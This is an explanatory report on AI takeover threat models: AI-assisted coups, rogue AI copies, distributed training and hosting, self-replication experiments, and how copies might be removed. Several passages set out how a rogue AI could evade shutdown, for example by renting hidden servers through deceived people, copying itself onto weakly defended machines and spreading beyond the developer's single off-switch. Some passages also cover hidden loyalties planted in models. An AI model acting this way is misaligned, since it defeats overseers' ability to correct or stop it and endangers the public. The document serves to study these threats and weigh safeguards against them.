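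The people most likely to discover a hidden loyalty work at the AI developers, and their work may be automated well before that of electricians. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that AI has made rapid progress on research tasks whose results are easy to check. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Developers therefore probably still need human researchers for some of the hardest judgements, but they may not need hundreds of them on every project.

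### Could AI copies simply outnumber people?

A rogue AI needs electricity and repairs. The blogger and philanthropic adviser Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that it could overcome this dependence even if it were no smarter than a person.

Karnofsky supposes that someone builds an AI that can do anything a person can do from a computer. Running a model takes so much less compute than training it that the compute used to train this one could run several hundred million copies for a year, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky thinks that if they all worked together against humanity, they could gain control of enough robots, weapons and computer systems to win.

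The number of copies is very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that the largest AI company will have 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, which would perform about 10²³ operations a second in practice. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The company could therefore run roughly a million to ten billion human-level workers, if AI uses each operation as efficiently as a brain does. The same calculation for the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 gives between 14,000 and 140 million.

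Karnofsky admits that people could attack or shut down the few sites that held most of the servers, so the AIs would first need somewhere safe. They might pay people to rent property and servers for them, trick or threaten people into doing so, or make a company's own machines appear to be doing normal work. Sharp's theory is therefore relevant even to a rogue AI, because its human helpers could refuse. However, people who think they are renting servers to an ordinary business have no reason to refuse.

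Kapoor and colleagues' position suggests an answer to Karnofsky, though they weren't replying to him. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility of AI improving itself, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. For example, an AI might propose a new drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials would still take years. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the largest economic and social effects would take decades, with people and organisations mostly remaining in control.

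Institutions would have to test, buy and trust AI systems before letting them run power stations and armies, which is a good reason to doubt that hundreds of millions of copies would soon be doing so. The delay would also give people time to notice problems, and Kapoor and colleagues want governments to use that time to make society more resilient.

It is less reassuring about deliberate attempts to take power. Some institutions are slow partly because many people have to agree, and a coup leader or a hostile AI would try to avoid asking them. A plotter needs AI in only a few important posts, not throughout the economy, and an army could rush to adopt it during a war. But Karnofsky's AIs would need much more than a few posts to survive without people, because they would have to keep chips, power and spare parts coming for years. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a small group of people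 using an obedient AI would face fewer practical obstacles than an AI acting alone.

### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt safeguards before AI can seriously help with a coup. Most of these safeguards are meant to preserve a protection that the need for human helpers used to provide.

| Safeguard | What it would preserve |
| --- | --- |
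| Train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | A soldier's or official's refusal of an unlawful order |
| Require several officials to approve important orders to military AI | The need to persuade more than one person |
| Build military AI with systems from several independent developers | The chance that one part of an army refuses when another obeys |
| Divide model development among teams and have several people review the code | Colleagues who might notice a hidden loyalty |
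| Give independent auditors access to training data and the inside of the model | Outsiders' ability to find what the developer missed or hid |
| Use the best hacking AI to strengthen important computer systems before wider release | The lawful government's control of its own machines |
| Share strategic AI with legislators, opposition parties and the public where safe | Opponents' ability to compete with the leader's advice |
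| Tell several outside bodies what a developer's most capable models can do | Enough warning for others to act |

The audits seem the most testable. In an experiment the paper cites, a team that could only question a model failed to find an objective researchers had hidden in it, while the teams with access to its training data found it. An auditor without that access may therefore wrongly reassure people about a model.

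Training AI to obey the law is hard, partly because both sides in a constitutional crisis will say the law is with them. A leader could feed a military AI false reports, or use a better AI to search for a legal argument that the military one would accept. But an army can't rely on an AI that refuses too readily, since it might reject a lawful order during an invasion.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend that developers restrict government uses of AI through their contracts. They are right that a government can't change such a contract alone, but it can buy from someone else or put pressure on the developer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. They concede that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but expect the safeguards to work better against opportunists, who might never consider a coup without an easy chance. A single government AI project would make such a chance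 more likely, so they would avoid one unless it was needed to reduce other dangers. If a government insisted on one, they suggest having the legislature approve the project's senior appointments.

These safeguards would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment. They would keep people in a few sensitive posts, but everyone else could still lose their leverage at work. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

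Keeping people in the sensitive posts might not be very expensive. If a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue kept 500 researchers whom AI could replace, at $500,000 a year each, they would cost $250 million, or 0.5% of revenue. The delays would probably cost more, because AI agents would have to wait until the researchers understood their work and approved it. A developer in a close race would be tempted to let the researchers approve the work without reading it.

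## How spreading a system over many sites changes the odds

A controller can make an AI system harder to destroy by running it at more sites. If every site holds a full copy, an opponent has to disable all of them, and the chance of that falls very quickly as the number of sites grows. But spreading the system out protects it much better against fires, missiles and county board decisions than against an order to its controller, and it may not preserve much of the system's capacity.

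### Baran's three networks

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, studied how several hundred communications stations could stay in contact after an enemy attack. His *On Distributed Communications* (1964) compared three layouts. In a centralised network every station connects to one hub, so losing the hub cuts everyone off. A decentralised network links several hubs, but losing a few of them can still break it. In a distributed network each station connects to its neighbours, as in a fishing net, with no hubs, so messages can take many routes.

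Baran simulated attacks on a square grid of 324 stations. Every station had the same chance of being destroyed, which he varied from zero to one. He measured the share of stations that survived and could still reach the largest group of survivors, so an intact station that was cut off counted as lost. He also varied the number of links. Redundancy level one used the fewest links that could join all the stations, and level three used three times as many.

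If an attack destroys half the stations, at most half can stay in the network, however well they are linked. Baran asked how many more would be lost because the surviving stations couldn't reach each other. At a redundancy level of about three, the network lost hardly any this way, even under very heavy attack, and adding more links helped little. Beyond a certain level of damage, though, the network broke up quickly. As long as the stations worked, links could be down about half the time with little harm to the network.

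This result depended on the network's ability to find any route that still existed. When Baran gave each pair of stations three fixed routes instead, even slight damage caused a marked loss. He therefore proposed dividing messages into standard blocks, which automatic switches would send along whichever route was open, with no central control point. Engineers now call this packet switching, and the internet uses it. An AI service is likewise safer if its software can send a request to any surviving site than if it relies on one reserve site chosen in advance.

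### Networks with a few large hubs

Many real networks have hubs that nobody planned. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two networks, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. One was even, with roughly the same number of links at every point, and the other was "scale-free", with only a few links at most points and very many at a handful. The researchers removed points either at random, to imitate breakdowns, or starting with the most linked, to imitate an informed attacker.

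When the scale-free network lost 5% of its points at random, the average distance between the remaining points did not change. Losing the 5% with the most links doubled that distance, and losing about 18% this way broke the network into small pieces. The even network broke up at about 28%, almost regardless of how the points were chosen. A map of the internet from that time behaved like the scale-free network. Removing 2.5% of its points at random had no effect, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled the average distance. The internet has changed a lot since then, so the contrast between random and targeted losses is more useful today than the exact figures.

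Today's AI hosting resembles the scale-free network, but its hubs are mostly companies rather than sites. Losing the five largest sites would remove perhaps an eighth of the world's AI compute, whereas one letter to Anthropic made two models unavailable to everyone.

The comparison with communications networks fails for sites that run a finished model, because a site with the weights, chips and power can keep answering local users even if every other site is lost. A telephone exchange that can't reach any other is nearly useless, which is why Baran counted it as lost. When a controller loses AI sites of this kind, capacity therefore falls roughly in proportion to the chips lost, with no sudden breaking point. Training across several sites is closer to Baran's problem, because the sites have to exchange results.

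A map of cables also doesn't show who controls the sites. A company could connect its sites in a perfect grid and still shut them all down with one instruction.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose each of *n* sites holds a full copy of a system, and an attack or disaster disables each site with probability *p*. If the sites fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is *p*ⁿ. The table below assumes an extremely destructive attack, with *p* = 0.9, and sites of equal capacity.

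| Number of sites | Chance that all fail | Average capacity left | Chance of keeping at least half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 12% | 10% | less than 0.001% |
| 86 | about 0.01% | 10% | practically zero |

Each site has a 10% chance of surviving, so the average capacity left is 10% however many sites there are. With one site, the owner keeps either everything or nothing. With 86 sites, some capacity almost certainly survives, but rarely more than about a sixth of the original. Spreading the system therefore protects its existence more than its power. This makes the system harder to eliminate permanently, but it matters less to someone who only wants to weaken it for a while.

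The value of *p* may fall as the number of sites grows. An opponent able to disable ten sites could shut down a system that had only three. If sites were equal in capacity, the same opponent would leave a 20-site system with half its capacity and an 86-site system with 88%. Spreading a system over more sites therefore also protects its capacity against an opponent with limited means.

Spreading a system over many sites makes it more likely to fail if each site holds a different part and there are no duplicates. Suppose an owner divides a single copy among 16 sites, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. The system needs all 16, so its chance of surviving is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, compared with 90% if everything were at one site. The owner can fix this by storing each part at three sites of its own. A part is then lost only if all three of its sites fail, which has a probability of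 0.1³, so the system's chance of surviving rises to (1 − 0.001)¹⁶, or about 98%.

### Causes that affect every site

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that sites fail independently. *On Distributed Communications Networks* (Baran, 1962) had already noted that adding elements to a network can bring an exponential benefit, but only if whatever disrupts them affects each one more or less independently.

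Let *c* be the probability that a single cause disables every site. The chance of losing the whole system is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ. If *c* is 5% and *p* is still 0.9, this comes to 17% for 20 sites and 5.01% for 86. Adding more sites cannot bring it below 5%. An owner that already had 86 sites would gain almost nothing from another hundred, and would do better to reduce *c*.

A faulty update can affect all the sites at once if they all install it. So can a court order to the developer, or a law, if all the sites are in one country. A war can affect every site in a region, as happened to Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

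Spreading a system over many sites protects it far more against a missile, an arsonist or a county board, which normally affect one site at a time, than against an order that every site obeys.

A company that builds many small data centres needs more permits, but it loses less from each refusal, and its projects may be too small to fall under rules such as New York's pause. More sites also need more technicians and guards, so more people could refuse to work. However, each group of workers could stop only a small part of the system, and the whole workforce would have to act together to stop all of it.

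If an AI goes rogue, a cause of failure shared by all its sites may be the best protection people have. A developer that can still send one instruction to every site can stop the AI everywhere, but it loses that ability if the AI copies itself to machines the developer doesn't control.

### Running a finished model in many places

Inference is fairly easy to spread. Each site needs enough chip memory to hold the weights. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with a trillion weights needs at least 25 of these chips, plus some memory for the requests it is processing. Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce the 25 chips to seven, usually with some loss of quality.

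The chips that run one copy of the model need very fast connections between them, so operators normally keep them in the same building. Separate sites don't have to exchange anything while they answer requests, and users mostly send and receive text, which an ordinary internet connection can handle. A frontier developer could therefore run its model from hundreds of modest sites, though large sites usually cost less per chip to run.

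A group can also run a model without any one site holding all of it. BigScience's *Petals*, a volunteer project, lets each participant load part of a model onto a home graphics card and connect to others who hold the rest. It produces up to six tokens (words or parts of words) a second from a model with 70 billion weights. That is about as fast as people read, which is enough for a chat, but an AI agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to finish a job would need more than four and a half hours. Splitting a model this way lets people with cheap hardware use it, but it would be a poor way to run a large number of agents.

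### Training over slow connections

Training is harder to spread because the chips normally have to share their changes to the weights several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains.

Training a large model over home internet connections would take far too long if the machines had to share every update. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion weights, and assumes an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, which is typical for consumers. Each exchange would take about eight days. Training the model took some 235,000 updates, so communication alone would take around 5,000 years.

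Google DeepMind researchers proposed a solution in 2023 called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It divides the chips into *M* groups, which may be far apart, and works as follows:

1. Every group starts with the same weights, *θ*, and its own share of the data.
2. Each group trains alone for *H* steps. Group *m* ends up with slightly different weights, *θ*ₘ.
3. The groups share their changes and average them: Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (*θ* − *θ*ₘ).
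4. A second optimisation step uses Δ to update the shared weights. It gives extra weight to changes that keep pointing in the same direction, which works better than simply averaging the groups' weights.
5. All the groups begin again from the new shared weights.

DiLoCo's developers found that *H* could be as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, exchanging changes once every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to about 15 months. The chips can also do much of the communication while they continue training.

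However, the groups drift apart between exchanges, more so as their number grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a run in one place.

Under the original method, one slow or broken group could delay all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem. Groups send updates to a central synchroniser, which waits for a minimum number of groups and a short grace period, then combines the updates it has received and continues. A group that fails can catch up later.

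The researchers simulated a run on 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, so a chip failed every 26 seconds. Ordinary training used 58% of the available chip time, even with software that could drop broken machines and keep going. Dividing the chips into eight separate groups raised this to 88%, and the finished models did about equally well on tests. The researchers could also add groups to a run whenever spare chips became available, so an owner might replace a lost site with capacity elsewhere.

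Those failures were simulated, and the largest models in the quality comparison had only 9 billion weights. But *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a real run in which Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The run took less than a twentieth of the time that conventional methods would have needed.

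In Baran's terms this is still a centralised network, since every group communicates through the synchroniser. This is not much of a drawback for Google, which controls all the sites. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) comes closer to a distributed network. Its groups mix their updates without all having to agree exactly after each round, so training withstands communication failures better.

A rich company can lay fibre between its data centres instead of relying on ordinary internet connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate development from communities of volunteers who pool their machines. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build larger single sites first. That might change if counties kept refusing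 enormous campuses, because developers would have more reason to link several smaller ones.

Reinforcement learning, one stage of training, is already well suited to spreading over many sites. A model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Machines in different places can produce the attempts separately, using slightly outdated copies of the weights, and send back mostly text. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for its model INTELLECT-2, and producing the attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, more of their training becomes easy to spread.

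### The largest runs over the internet

Start-ups, rather than hyperscalers, have done most of the large training runs over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that anyone with suitable hardware could join. According to *ImportAI 449*, that run had about 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

Each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then sent only its largest changes, 64 out of every 4,096. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so the 64 took 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each would have taken 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. The participant kept the changes it hadn't sent and added them to the next round. Since participants also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, they sent more than 4,000 times less data than if they had shared a full update after every step.

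A run can have many sites and many owners and still depend on a few common services. In this project, all the participants exchanged their changes through storage provided by one company, Cloudflare, and a validator decided whose contributions to include.

The table compares four training runs done over the internet with Llama 2, which Meta trained in conventional data centres and released in 2023. The compute figures use a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token of training text. The MMLU scores come from tests by Lidin and colleagues. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

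| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate operations | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | not reported |
| Llama 2 (conventional) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

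Covenant-72B did slightly better than Llama 2 on this exam with a little over half the compute, though it did worse on some other tests. This shows that training over ordinary internet connections can produce a model about as good as a leading open-weight one from 2023, though still far behind the best models of 2026. It doesn't show that internet training is more efficient, because Covenant-72B also benefited from newer training data.

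A model's number of weights is a poor guide to how much compute its training used. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls the project the largest of its kind, but the run stopped after about two days to save money and used roughly 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, in July 2025. The company announced in March 2026 that it was retraining the model in public and would release the weights when it finished.

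In Covenant-72B, every participant had to hold the whole model, which meant renting hardware at about $50 an hour. Orion-100B instead split its model into 16 parts, each small enough for a single older chip that costs as little as $1.25 an hour. Three chips worked on each part, 48 in all, spread over five American data centres. Cruz reports that the system trained about 65% as fast as one with all its chips in one place. The project hasn't yet shown that it can finish a large model, or that its method works as well on strangers' unreliable home computers.

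Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, is more optimistic. It reports that in June 2026 a project called Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion weights on thousands of mixed chips, including gaming cards, and concludes that no major objection to this approach still holds, but the objection about scale does. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional ones, such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within the range it gave for internet runs. Companies seldom publish these figures, and the gap could be smaller for some leading models, which may have needed much less compute than the largest.

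Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training runs. If both rates continued, the gap between the two kinds of run would shrink by a factor of four every year, and Epoch AI calculates that it would close in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that this will happen so soon, mainly because volunteers and small companies would have to gather an enormous number of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have carried out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That would have been enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation, but not to match the largest runs of 2025. The Bitcoin network shows that people will build far more if it pays. Its hardware is worth around $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Based on these two examples,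 Epoch AI thinks internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

### Better methods reduce the compute needed

An internet project doesn't have to match the frontier's compute to reproduce something the frontier did a few years earlier. Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the same result takes less compute each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the rate by combining scores from 38 tests into a single measure of capability, *C*. They relate it to the number of training operations, *F*, with this formula:

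*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

In this formula, *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same capability with *e* to the power Δ*b*/*k* times less compute. The researchers estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data for models of different sizes. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about six.

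At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 3 × 10²⁴ two years later. After three years it would take 4.6 × 10²³, almost exactly what Covenant-72B used. But the estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain at all to a fiftyfold gain each year, and the answer depends heavily on which Llama models they use for *k*:

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after two years | Time to reach Covenant-72B's compute |
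| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (bottom of the range) | 10²⁶ | never |
| 4 (Llama 2 models only) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 years |
| 6 (central estimate) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 years |
| 20 (Llama 3.1 models only) | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.8 years |
| 50 (top of the range) | 4 × 10²² | 1.4 years |

The extrapolation assumes that the gain continues at the same rate and is the same for small and large runs. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test the second assumption. If most of the improvements work only at very large scale, a small project will benefit much less.

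It also assumes that outsiders learn the methods and can get similar data. A company that keeps its best techniques secret may lower its own training costs without helping others do the same. Many small models also learn partly from the outputs of larger ones, which somebody had to train first, so the researchers left such models out of their estimate.

Frontier developers benefit from better methods too, so these gains don't by themselves close the gap. But they do make a fixed level of capability available in more places, which is what matters when the concern is a particular danger, such as a model that can break into secure systems. Epoch AI points out that rules enforced through large data centres don't cover models that people can train without them. A government that relied on watching the biggest sites might therefore control the first model with a dangerous ability, but control later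 ones for only a few years.

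## Whether a system copied across the world could be removed

If a rogue AI copied itself onto machines that its developer didn't own, people would have to find the copies and remove them faster than the AI made new ones. In 2026 they probably could, because a copy of a frontier model needs hardware that is hard to steal unnoticed. But small models are improving quickly, and some clean-ups of infected computers have taken years.

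### A scenario from 2024

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), written for METR, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes described how an AI system might spread too widely to be shut down. In their scenario, a capable model's weights get out of its developer's control through open release, theft or the model's own actions. Copies of the model then earn money, for instance through online scams, and spend it on chips to run more copies. They spread over many hidden locations so that the authorities can't shut them all down. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to this, but they were writing about future models.

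*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how two developers changed their policies on autonomous replication. Anthropic at first listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer affects releases. Models got much better at autonomous replication over roughly the same period.

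### Can models make and keep copies of themselves?

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, an early set of tests for autonomous replication, in 2025. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources and the model's weights, setting the weights up on a new machine and staying there for a long time. The five models tested succeeded at many of the steps, but none posed a credible threat. The UK's AI Security Institute, which developed the tests, warns that autonomous replication may be especially hard to reverse. Success in the institute's evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues, but the institute saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously.

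Other researchers have tested the whole process at once. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), from Fudan University, reports that 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The test was fairly easy because the systems didn't have to break into anything first.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI models could break into another machine and get a working copy of a model running there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%, excluding runs in which the model refused. Claude had no access to its own weights and copied an open-weight model called Qwen instead, so the test did not measure whether Claude could escape from Anthropic.

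After one prompt, a small version of Qwen copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, leaving a working copy at each stop. But the researchers had given each target machine one easily exploited flaw and no further defences, and had told the model where the machines were. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle in real life.

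In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard, Papernot and colleagues (2026) tested a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. They ran it 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses, and it reached 62% of them on average. An open-weight model small enough to run on one AI chip planned each attack, and infected machines without such a chip got their instructions from those that had one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this better evidence of adaptation than of stealth, because the researchers deliberately did not make the worm hard to detect. Ordinary measures such as patching software and isolating infected machines would still block its routes.

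In October 2026 Anthropic published tests on much cheaper hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that Anthropic's researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and that the setup worked, but slowly. In a separate test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, while smaller models completed only some of the steps. Anthropic expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), the company said such a system would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off".

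Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", because the researchers had told the programs to spread and the target devices required no password. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, says he expects self-replicating models to appear but thinks they may work differently, with a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

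These results show that models can copy themselves across weakly defended machines when told to, but not that the copies could survive for months while people tried to remove them. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, said in May that as far as he knew nobody had used a locally run language model this way outside a laboratory, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

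### How fast people would have to remove the copies

Suppose 10,000 copies are running and their number doubles every ten days. That is a growth rate, *g*, of about 6.9% a day. If people remove copies at a rate of *r* a day, the number left after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = 10,000 × exp[(*g* − *r*) × *t*]

where exp means the number *e* raised to the power in brackets. The population shrinks only if *r* is larger than *g*.

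| Removed per day | What happens to the population | Copies after 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Doubles every 10 days | 5.1 million |
| 5% | Doubles every 36 days | 57,000 |
| 6.9% | Stays the same | 10,000 |
| 10% | Down to the last copy after about 300 days | 630 |
| 20% | Down to the last copy after about 70 days | none |

Removing 5% of the copies a day would take a huge effort, and the number of copies would still grow. Removing 10% a day would eventually eliminate them all, but it would take most of a year.

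An effort too weak to remove 10,000 copies might still remove the first few. If every copy independently faces the same odds, and people remove 5% of copies a day, a lone copy and all its descendants have a 72% chance (5 ÷ 6.9) of dying out. For ten copies the chance falls to about 4%, and for a hundred it is practically zero. Acting early helps a great deal, though officials may still be arguing then about whether an AI is responsible.

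The ten-day figure is only an illustration. Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, people would have to remove copies at a rate of more than 23% a day to make the number fall. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling about every day and a half, though the network was full of weaknesses.

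The formula leaves out the hardware each copy needs. An AI that has taken over most of the suitable machines can't keep doubling, even if people remove none of its copies. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a Palisade simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of targets and produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. That would be a doubling every 53 minutes, and Palisade presents it as an upper limit.

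The removal rate wouldn't stay constant either. People would probably find the most conspicuous copies first, so the last hundred could take much longer than the table suggests. A copy of the weights on a disconnected drive isn't running, but someone could start the process again from it. But if defenders fix a machine's weakness as they clean it, the AI has one fewer machine to return to.

### What happened to three large botnets

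The closest precedent is the removal of botnets, large groups of infected devices that criminals control over the internet. Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008, infected perhaps 10 million Windows computers. In 2009, Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses in more than 100 countries cut most of the infected computers off from the worm's operators, who eventually abandoned it. But *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, and that national centres for helping people clean their computers had had no visible effect.

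Gameover Zeus, which stole money from bank accounts, had infected between 500,000 and a million computers. It was a harder target because its machines passed instructions to one another without relying on a central server. At the start of June 2014, police from more than ten countries and several security companies took control of it from its operators within days. The US Justice Department reported on July 11 that nearly all the infected machines were out of the criminals' control, but that infections had fallen by only 31%. By then a new version had appeared, and the police hadn't caught the alleged leader.

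The Mirai malware infected some 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016. A Mirai attack that October cut off Amazon, PayPal, Twitter and other sites for many users, according to Engadget. Its three creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but one of them had already published the code, so other people kept producing new versions. Arresting the developer of an open-weight model would have the same weakness, since anyone with the files could keep running or modifying the model.

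One internet provider got Mirai removed much faster by blocking some infected customers' normal internet access until they dealt with the infection. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Orçun Çetin and colleagues, 2019) found that 92% of those customers' infections were gone within 14 days. Customers who got only an email did no better than those who got no warning.

The three clean-ups give rough removal rates to set against the formula:

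| Clean-up | Result | Removed per day | Fastest growth it could match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conficker | From about 10 million to 1 million in six years | 0.1% | Doubling every 22 months |
| Gameover Zeus | 31% fewer in six weeks | 0.9% | Doubling every 11 weeks |
| Mirai, at one provider | 92% fewer in two weeks | 18% | Doubling every 4 days |

Only the Mirai rate would be enough against copies that double every ten days, and it would fall short if they doubled every three days. That rate also somewhat overstates how well the method would work against an AI. Restarting a device was enough to delete Mirai, so more than half of the infections disappeared even among customers who weren't warned. An AI that had saved its weights on the device could survive a restart. Thousands of internet providers would also have to do what this one did, including some in countries that didn't want to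 help.

Defenders limited the harm from Conficker and Gameover Zeus mainly by taking over the channels through which criminals sent orders to infected computers. An infected computer that receives no orders does little harm, so slow cleaning mattered less. Defenders couldn't count on this with AI copies that decide for themselves what to do. They would have to clean the machines, and the copies might adapt in the meantime, whereas Conficker's operators had to write each new version themselves.

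### Three last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do quickly and alone if ordinary removal failed. Vermeer assumes a worst case in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Such an AI might also be able to survive without people to maintain its machines. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and covers three that could have a global effect.

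The most destructive is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, where they would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. For this to make sense, four things would have to be true:

1. The pulses would damage enough of the hardware that the AI uses. Nobody can know this without trying it, and buildings shield the equipment inside them, perhaps especially large data centres.
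2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people, who would lose much of the electricity and communications they needed to keep fighting it.
4. Other nuclear powers wouldn't mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and respond in kind.

Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. The removal formula gives another reason for doubt. If the pulses destroyed 90% of the copies and the rest kept doubling every ten days, the AI would have as many copies as before in 33 days. The loss of so many machines might slow its recovery, but it would slow everyone else's recovery too.

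Shutting down the internet would keep the AI from spreading and make it harder for its copies to work together. But the internet has no central switch, so the United States would need to control many organisations at once, a lot of them foreign. A capable AI might also find other routes, and physically disconnecting everything would be impossible in the time available. Hospitals, banks, power companies and armed forces also depend on the internet, so a long shutdown would do enormous harm.

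Shutting down the internet wouldn't remove any existing copies, as Vermeer points out, and people would have to organise the removal without it. In the example above, if copying stopped completely and people could still remove 5% of the copies a day, removing them all would take about six months. It is hard to imagine a government keeping the internet off for that long.

The third option is to fight the AI with other AI. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread to the same machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. The other, a "hunter/killer", would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Vermeer considers such tools the most likely of the three options to work, but also highly speculative. A hunter might escape control itself if it had enough freedom to beat the rogue AI, but might lose if it were strictly limited. The hunter would have the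 advantage of running on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever hardware it could find. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, draws a similar idea from the worm experiment, suggesting that people may need to release AI agents that act like white blood cells.

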